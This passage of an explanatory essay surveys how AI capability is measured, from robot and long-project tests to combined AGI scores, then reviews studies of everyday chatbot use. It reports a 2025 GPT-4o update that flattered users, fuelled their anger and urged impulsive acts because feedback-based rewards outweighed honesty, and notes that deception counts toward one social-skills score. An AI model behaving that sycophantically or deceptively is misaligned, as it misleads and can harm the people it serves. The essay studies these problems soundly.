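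Some of the tasks require the robot to find something out, such as where a marker pen is hidden, or to work out an indirect method, such as pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 per cent of attempts, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was also the first model to unfold a T-shirt, after other models had failed 143 times.

These success rates don't show how the robot compares with people. Most adults can unfold a T-shirt on the first try, but they would probably do worse if they had to use two mechanical arms and a camera. The best human baseline would come from people operating the same robot.

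The progress weakens Rodney Brooks's case for building intelligence up from movement. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that general models, which learned mostly from text and pictures, now hold the top two places in the company's ranking of robot-control systems, ahead of those designed for robots. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in the subject, but it also reports that most tasks with real robots remain unsolved and that the robots are slow.

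Speed is the more serious problem. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra put blocks in a bowl in 19 out of 20 attempts, but took 18.56 seconds to make a single decision. Putting a pen in a holder took it four hours and cost $55. A BMW production line allows 37 seconds to load a part, which is enough time for about two decisions. Wang's requirement that an intelligent system work in real time therefore matters in practice, and a test with no time limit can't show whether a system meets it.

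Results also depend heavily on the tasks. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports on Robots' Last Exam, a test of workplace tasks such as making milk tea and coffee. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for physical manipulation. In the same month, the same model could succeed at two-fifths of one set of physical tasks and none of another.

Robot tests can also measure learning. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee had GPT-6 Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. The painting got much better over five attempts. A company's chosen demonstration is weak evidence, but *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a more careful test. Each model practises every task five times with a simulated humanoid robot and keeps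 only the notes and code it has written. It then does the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, so a model that had merely memorised the practice room would do badly.

### Work that takes days

Long projects add another kind of uncertainty, because an early mistake may not show until much later. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as designing a product or making an animation. Half of the projects had taken the human freelancers more than 11 hours. Evaluators compare each result with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. At first the best agent succeeded in only 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Mowshowitz called Claude Fable 5.2's improvement on the index large and important, and took it as proof that the model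 could do tasks that had been impossible before.

This index answers part of Melanie Mitchell's objection to measuring AI by small tasks, since each project is a whole piece of paid work. But a project is smaller than a job. The agent gets a written brief and all the necessary files, whereas a freelancer often has to find out what the client really wants, and an employee has to notice work that nobody has assigned.

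AI models can still do badly on very long projects. 新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026) describes a test in which the programmer Theo Browne asks models to rewrite the software behind the TypeScript programming language in Rust, another language. GPT-6.2 Astra worked for seven days and made no progress. The article also reports that the model used 64.1 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

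Browne's trial is one project by one tester, with no human comparison, so it can't show how often such failures happen. But it shows that a system can learn a small game faster than people and still spend a week on a project without making progress. Each level of the game lasts a few minutes and ends with a clear sign of success, whereas a programmer rewriting a large piece of software has to decide what would count as progress by the end of the first day, and stop and ask for help if there hasn't been any.

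## Combined scores, and how the choice of abilities changes them

Several researchers have tried to summarize a model's abilities in one number, which is hard when a model can learn a small game faster than people do and then waste a week on a programming project. They have to choose which abilities to test, how much each one counts and how to combine the results. Depending on these choices, the same weakness in dealing with people can look disastrous or trivial.

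### Ten components worth 10 per cent each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They derived ten components from the broad abilities in the CHC model, leaving out physical abilities such as touch and motor skill. Each component is worth 10 per cent of the total score, and an AI must score 100 per cent to count as AGI.

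| Component | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, theory of mind, planning, adaptation | 0% | 7% |
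| Working memory | Holding and changing words, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently without inventing them | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
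| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are out of date, and later models would presumably do better. Hendrycks and colleagues list only these two models on the definition's website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on their scores. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, the ability to work out a sorting rule and notice when it changes without warning. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a related test, has since risen from under 1 per cent to 100, but one test is not enough to calculate a new total.

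Theory of mind counts for 2 per cent of the total, as part of on-the-spot reasoning. To get it, a system must score at least as well as humans on two published sets of questions, which means 87.5 per cent on one and 85.4 per cent on the other. GPT-4 got none of the 2 per cent and GPT-5 got all of it.

Emotional ability has no component of its own, but Hendrycks and colleagues say that several components together cover interpersonal skills. They put knowing how others feel under common sense, with the sample question of whether people would typically get mad at someone who burned children for fun. Reading facial expressions comes under visual processing, and one of the speed tasks is to pick the angriest voice. The list doesn't include calming someone down, negotiating or cooperating. The question about burning children is also so easy that answering it correctly is almost no evidence of how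 a system would treat an upset colleague.

A system with no theory of mind would lose only 2 per cent, so it could still score a near-perfect 98 per cent. But it wouldn't be AGI by this definition, which requires every point and so makes theory of mind as necessary as mathematics, whatever its weight.

### Why equal weights are still a choice

In people, on-the-spot reasoning predicts performance on many other tests, but this may not hold for AI, so Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the components equally rather than assume that any mattered more than another.

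Even with equal weights, the score depends on how abilities are divided into components. The psychologist Kevin McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reproduces, treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had also combined them and weighted the nine resulting components equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61 per cent with the same answers. If they had instead accepted the evidence from MacCann and colleagues that emotional intelligence is a broad ability, it would have become an eleventh component, worth about 9 per cent of the total score.

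*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise concludes that the CHC model fixes the list of abilities more firmly than it fixes the weights or the rule for combining scores. It adds that the definition leaves open whether a system may wait for a prompt before showing an ability. This matters a great deal for social abilities, because a system that recognises distress only when asked about it could pass a theory-of-mind test and still ignore a caller who mentions a tight chest while changing an appointment.

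*A bad definition of agi* makes a more basic complaint, that the definition uses theories of human minds to decide where intelligence begins and ends. This is true of any definition based on a human standard. It is a good objection to using the score for every possible mind, but a weak one to using it for human-level AI, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure.

### Google DeepMind's profile of ten faculties

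*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, includes social cognition among its ten main faculties. Eight of the ten are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite faculties that combine several basic ones.

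The appendix divides social cognition into three parts. Social perception is interpreting faces, voices and body language. Theory of mind includes reasoning about emotions as well as beliefs and intentions. Social skills cover following social norms, cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. The appendix lists expressing emotion by voice separately, under generation. It omits managing one's own emotions, which makes sense because the list has to apply to machines that may have no emotions.

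Burnell and colleagues propose an evaluation in three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check them.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma. They should get the same instructions and tools as the system.
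3. Work out what share of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, and publish the ten results as a profile.

This would give a more consistent human baseline than the one Hendrycks and colleagues use, which varies from test to test. For science and history, they accept top marks in American school exams, which often put a pupil in the top fifth of those who take them. Full marks for induction require scoring in the top tenth of the population, while theory of mind requires only human-level performance on two sets of questions. Few adults, even well-educated ones, would meet the standard on every test.

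Even with one sample, "human-level" can be a higher standard than it sounds. One of Burnell and colleagues' example profiles describes a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties. Half of the sample falls below the median on each faculty, so if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above it on all ten. People who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others, so the real share would be larger, but many people of ordinary intelligence would still fail.

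Burnell and colleagues measure what a system accomplishes rather than how, which is the task reading of "simulating intelligence", and they would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Hendrycks and colleagues object when a system uses a search tool or a very long prompt to make up for poor memory, which they call a "capability contortion". An agent that keeps its discoveries in files, as some did in ARC-AGI-3, could therefore get credit for memory under the first framework and little or none under the second. The first framework suits buyers, because they use the whole system, but a researcher who wants to know why the agent fails on longer jobs may learn more from the second.

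The profile excludes propensities, meaning what a system tends to do, and Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring them separately. The list of social skills includes deception, which they acknowledge could be a harmful capability, so a system could raise its social cognition score by becoming better at deceiving people. Judging whether a high score is good news would also require evidence about how often the system deceives people without being asked to.

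The profiles Burnell and colleagues published describe hypothetical systems, partly because many of the tests don't exist yet. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, where they name social cognition as one of the five abilities with the largest gap in evaluation. They offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these abilities.

### One weak ability and several totals

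Suppose that someone fills in such a profile, and a system scores 90 on nine abilities and 20 on social cognition. With equal weights, the mean is

$$\frac{9 \times 90 + 20}{10} = 83$$

If social cognition counts for only 2 per cent, as theory of mind does for Hendrycks and colleagues, and the other nine abilities share the rest, the mean is

$$0.98 \times 90 + 0.02 \times 20 = 88.6$$

A third rule is to take the lowest score, which is 20. The geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) and the harmonic mean (ten divided by the sum of one over each score) fall between these extremes. Both give uneven scores a lower result than even scores with the same average.

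| Rule | Total | Gain if social cognition rises from 20 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean with social cognition at 2% | 88.6 | 1.4 |
| Equal-weight mean | 83 | 7 |
| Geometric mean | 77.4 | 12.6 |
| Harmonic mean | 66.7 | 23.3 |
| Minimum | 20 | 70 |

The last column shows what each rule encourages developers to do. If social ability has a weight of 2 per cent, raising each of the other nine abilities by about a point and a half would increase the combined score as much as eliminating the social weakness.

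Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the ordinary mean because it lets strengths make up for serious weaknesses. Fourati instead averages the scores from a range of averaging methods, from the harmonic mean to the ordinary one. This reduces GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 per cent and GPT-5's from 58 (one point above the published total) to 24 per cent.

The new figures are less reliable than they look. A geometric or harmonic mean is zero if any score is zero, and GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. Using one thousandth instead would give 31 per cent. Fourati notes that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but this may be a coincidence, because those puzzles test reasoning and GPT-5's zero was for memory storage.

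*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes another problem with equal weighting. A system with 90 per cent for speed and nothing for memory storage gets the same credit as one with 90 per cent for knowledge and nothing for speed. A slow system can still finish most jobs, but one that retains nothing can't learn from earlier mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that their total could mislead and recommend publishing the profile with it.

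The equal-weight mean suits someone who wants to follow general progress from year to year and has no particular use in mind. A very low weight for social cognition suits a buyer whose work hardly involves people, such as a mathematician who wants proofs checked. The minimum is suited to testing a claim that a system matches people at everything, because one clear failure refutes it. It is a poor measure of progress, since a system that scored 20 on all ten abilities would get the same result as the system in the example. It also depends entirely on one test, so a badly written set of social questions could decide the result.

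Most buyers would do better to set a minimum score for each ability the job requires before comparing averages. A clinic choosing a system to answer its phone might require at least 70 for social cognition. The example system would fail, however high its mathematics score.

The clinic would also need to know what "20" means. If it is the percentage of right answers on questions with five options, the system does no better than guessing. If it is the percentage of people in the sample whom the system outperforms, as in Burnell and colleagues' profiles, the system is below average, but the people it outperforms may include some who answer phones for a living.

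### The argument that AGI has already arrived

All these scoring rules penalise a system to some extent for a missing ability. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) largely reject this approach in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the *Nature* commentary in which they conclude that AGI already exists by reasonable standards. According to Erika Johnson's summary in an article for the University of California, they think general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like design or superhuman ability.

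They look instead for increasingly strong evidence, as people do when they judge one another. The first level is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which they don't require because hardly any humans achieve it. They conclude that leading language models have reached the first two levels, so if individual people have general intelligence, the models do too.

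Chen and colleagues argue, in passages that readers quoted on Daily Nous, that a system can lack some human abilities and still be intelligent. A system without a body could be intelligent, as an alien that communicated only by radio would be. So could a system that never sets its own goals, like the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when consulted. They also argue that slow learning doesn't matter, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. François Chollet would reject this last argument, since the slower learner is less intelligent by his definition.

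A person can lack an important ability and still be generally intelligent. Henry Molaison, an American who had brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, could form almost no lasting new memories afterwards, yet he scored above average on an intelligence test. The minimum rule would give him almost no general intelligence, which is plainly wrong. But he needed care for the rest of his life, so a missing ability can leave a person intelligent and still rule out most jobs.

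Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2026) wrote the main published reply, a letter in *Nature* titled *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. They argue that success at individual tasks, even at open mathematical problems, isn't enough evidence of general intelligence. They think Chen and colleagues confuse increasingly sophisticated statistical approximation with intelligence, and that claims to have reached AGI depend on changing the term's historical meaning.

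The point about approximation is the weaker of the two. It describes how the models work, but someone who accepts the task reading would want to know which tasks the method makes impossible. The philosopher Daniel Story made the stronger point, about the changed meaning, more precisely in a comment on Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Yet when critics say that some of those tasks need a body, they call this an "anthropocentric bias". Story finds this puzzling because their own definition takes humans as the measure.

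Chen and colleagues could answer that "almost all" allows exceptions, and that moving one's limbs isn't a cognitive task anyway. This is a reasonable defence for movement, but it wouldn't work for social cognition, because working out what a colleague wants is a cognitive task and people spend much of their lives on such tasks. As evidence of breadth, Johnson mentions mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Under the definition they started from, Chen and colleagues also need evidence that models can negotiate, cooperate and handle other people about as well as an ordinary adult.

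*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, criticises the commentary for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", but objects more to the question itself. If human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. An evaluator can avoid the problem by saying which abilities a system has and at what level, roughly as a profile does.

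### Matching profiles to jobs

A profile is more useful when it weights each capability by its importance to the work. For *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important 18 capabilities were for their tasks. The capabilities belong to four families: memory, executive control, understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative capabilities.

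They then estimated how much of each capability six AI systems have. A language model rated questions from existing tests by how much of each capability they demand, from 0 (none) to 5 (a level few people reach). The researchers used these ratings to estimate the level at which each system starts to fail. They compare this to knowing that an athlete can jump two metres, which predicts the next jump better than knowing that the athlete cleared 85 per cent of past attempts.

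The AI systems' performance varied more across capabilities than across model families, and the workplace activities depended on largely the same core capabilities. If that holds generally, a company disappointed with its AI system may gain more by giving it different work than by switching to another developer's model.

Prunty and colleagues combine the two sets of results into a suitability score for each task. The effect is easy to see with the earlier example. For a receptionist's work, where social cognition might deserve a weight of 40 per cent, a system with 90 on everything else and 20 on social cognition would score

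$$0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 20 = 62$$

The system would score 90 for checking proofs, where the social weight is zero. The ranking is sensible, but we can't tell from a score of 62 whether the system could do the receptionist's job at all. Prunty and colleagues say the same about their own scores, which measure how well a system's strengths match the task, not whether it reaches the level the task requires.

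The scores alone also cannot show that social abilities help to predict success at work. Social capabilities affect a suitability score because the researchers put them on the list and employees rated them as important. The employees may be right, since they know their own work, but they may also overlook abilities that every human colleague has. To test the prediction, researchers would have to try the systems at work, record how well they did, and compare how well suitability scores predicted those results with and without the social capabilities. If including the social capabilities did not improve predictions of complaints, errors and finished work, employers could leave them out. Prunty and colleagues recommend using their scores to choose which tasks to try in a pilot, which could also supply the records for this comparison.

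## What AI systems in everyday use show

A language model that can pick the kindest reply in a test may still flatter a real user who comes back every night. Developers and researchers have therefore studied records of ordinary use and run trials lasting weeks to learn how models tend to behave as well as what they can do.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admits that the update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

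The problem came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce replies like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI's score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

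Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and user approval has the rest, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 0.84 to 0.66. If the main signal's weight falls to 40 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.72, even if the model understands people as well as it did before.

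Before the release, OpenAI had run standard test questions, safety tests, spot checks by experts, and an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users. The model did well on the test questions, and the users seemed to like it. Some of the experts thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had helped to cause it. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

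By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics were good, and to try some updates on volunteers first.

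OpenAI's account doesn't include figures on how often the model flattered people or whether anyone was harmed, but it is good evidence that an update can change a system's tendencies without the developer's usual tests detecting the change.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already begun to study emotional use of ChatGPT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check more than 3 million conversations for 25 signs of such use, such as ChatGPT calling the user by a pet name. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations. The researchers also compared a random sample of users of ChatGPT's voice mode with its heaviest users, defined as anyone among the top 1,000 on a given day.

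Even among about 6,000 of these heavy users, the majority rarely or never showed most of the signs. A small number showed signs in more than half of their conversations. In a survey of 4,076 people, only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend.

An average can therefore hide the people most at risk. The Decoder reports a later OpenAI estimate that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of emotional dependence. The company calls the figure rough, but with 800 million weekly users it would mean 1.2 million people. A random sample of 1,000 users would include one or two of them on average.

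Records of use also can't show what caused the behaviour. In an early sample, most of the signs of emotional talk were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in typed ones. When the researchers assigned people to voice or text at random, they found no clear evidence that hearing a voice caused this difference, so people who already wanted an emotional conversation had probably chosen to speak.

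That random assignment was part of a four-week trial, which 981 of 2,539 recruits completed. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to chat by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

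Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* that none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. This revises an earlier finding by Phang and colleagues, from the same trial, that voice had benefits. People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whatever their condition. The correlation between time spent and change in contact with other people was −0.22, so time accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in that change.

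Researchers randomly assigned some participants a chatbot with a voice, but participants chose how long to talk to it. Someone whose closest friend had just moved away might have chatted more and seen fewer people for that reason alone. On average, participants were less lonely and socialised less after four weeks. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so these changes might have happened anyway. OpenAI employees worked on both studies, though the trial's main findings were not favourable to the company.

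### Making a chatbot warmer or colder

A later pair of trials tested the effect of a chatbot's manner more directly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, steered Meta's Llama 3.1 to create five versions. The coldest was formal and distant. The warmest joked, expressed simulated emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed an interest in building a relationship.

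In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a randomly chosen version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 adults had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. The table compares the warm and cold versions in the four-week trial. All measures except health use a scale of 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold ones | Change over the four weeks |
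|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 11 points higher in the first session | Lead fell to 4 points by the twentieth |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference | No significant change in the comparison |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10 points higher on average | Fell for all versions, faster for warm ones |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher on average | Rose for all versions, faster for warm ones |
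| Emotional and social health | No significant difference at the end | – |

People's enjoyment of the warm versions faded while their attachment grew. About 23 per cent of all participants came to like their chatbot less while feeling sadder about parting from it. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person would show it for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one. The pattern isn't a diagnosis, and much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. But if testing had stopped after the first session, the warm versions would have come out 11 points ahead and the growth in attachment would not have been seen.

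People became most attached to a moderately warm version of Llama, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones behaved more warmly. In warmth, the typical 2025 model fell between the unaltered Llama and the version people became most attached to.

People who spent the month discussing emotional matters ended it with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Compared with people in the single-conversation trial, the politics group had better emotional health at the end, while the emotional group was about the same. People who talked to the chatbot about feelings may therefore have missed a benefit rather than been harmed. The comparison between trials is less reliable than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

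After four weeks, users of the warm versions were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious. A single conversation had no such effect. The researchers had changed the model's manner, and the trial gave no evidence that this made it conscious. Users' impressions are therefore poor evidence about what a system experiences, even after a month of daily contact.

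### Companion chatbots: allegations and findings

Most people in these studies were adults using general-purpose systems. There is more concern about companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, and about users who are young, lonely or ill.

Several families have sued over the deaths of young users. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide, alleging that its chatbot had drawn him into a harmful relationship. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. At that stage a judge considers whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts were true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had decided the case.

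In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind the chatbot Replika €5 million after finding that it had processed users' data without a proper legal basis and failed to check their ages. This finding establishes that the company did too little to keep children out, but not that the chatbot damaged anyone's mental health.

Studies of chatbot users have found both benefits and harms. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes work by Marita Skjuve and others in which many Replika users reported friendship and support, while some became strongly dependent. Auren Liu and others identified a group of companion-chatbot users who reported both less loneliness and more problematic use. Linnea Laestadius and others found that some people felt intense loss when the company behind their chatbot changed it. Their evidence came from online forum posts, which can show that such distress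 occurs but not how common it is.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year. Those who kept using it for companionship tended to have lower well-being later, apparently because they had less contact with people. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, though the researchers adjusted for this. They also couldn't rule out that people who were already withdrawing from others had turned to the chatbot.

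Trials with a comparison group have found less dramatic effects. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Compared with the games, the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the games had proved more habit-forming. In another trial, by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and others, people exchanged daily messages with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen person. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that loneliness fell among those who texted a person and that the chatbot was less effective.

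These results suggest that companions neither harm nor help the typical user very much. They are weak evidence about suicidal teenagers, whom researchers could not ethically assign to a chatbot they suspected was dangerous. Evidence about such users will have to come mainly from case records and non-randomised comparisons, which make it much harder to establish cause.

### How OpenAI scores emotional reliance

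In October 2025 OpenAI introduced a test of emotional reliance, in which a language model checks whether ChatGPT's replies break the company's rules against encouraging unhealthy dependence or attachment. The test therefore measures how ChatGPT tends to behave, unlike a multiple-choice test of emotional knowledge.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) describes a more demanding version. A simulated user tries to get the model to break the rules over a long conversation. The user's messages depend on the model's replies, so problems can build up as they might with a real person. The score is the share of all the model's replies that stay within the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961 and the model it replaced scored 0.989, but the difference was not statistically significant.

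A score of 0.961 sounds almost perfect, but it means that about 4 replies in 100 broke the rules. If each reply had that chance independently, a conversation with 50 replies would have a probability of

$$0.961^{50} \approx 0.14$$

of containing no violation at all. Real violations probably cluster in certain conversations, so more conversations would be free of them than this suggests. OpenAI also chose difficult cases, so the score isn't an estimate of how ChatGPT behaves in ordinary use. Still, a developer should publish the share of conversations with a violation as well as the share of replies.

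The same tests showed a significant fall in the self-harm score, from 0.967 to 0.901. OpenAI released the model anyway, reporting that experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI also trusted live results over a warning in April 2025, but those results were mostly about whether users liked the model, while these were about whether it gave harmful replies.

OpenAI has a separate test for users under 18, for whom the model should not present itself as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. OpenAI also still uses the simulated conversations, which its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists among the tests for a model released in October.

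The simulations are a clear improvement on grading a single reply, but they can't show whether real users stop seeing their friends. A model could follow every rule and still leave some people more isolated after a month. To test for this, a developer could randomly assign consenting users to the old version or the new one for several weeks, then compare the share of each group that became dependent. Comparing heavy users with light ones would again run into the problem that people choose how much they chat.

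Such a trial would have to be large. If 0.15 per cent of users normally show signs of dependence and a new version doubled that, each group would need roughly 16,000 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of significance. Few universities could run a trial that large, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could.
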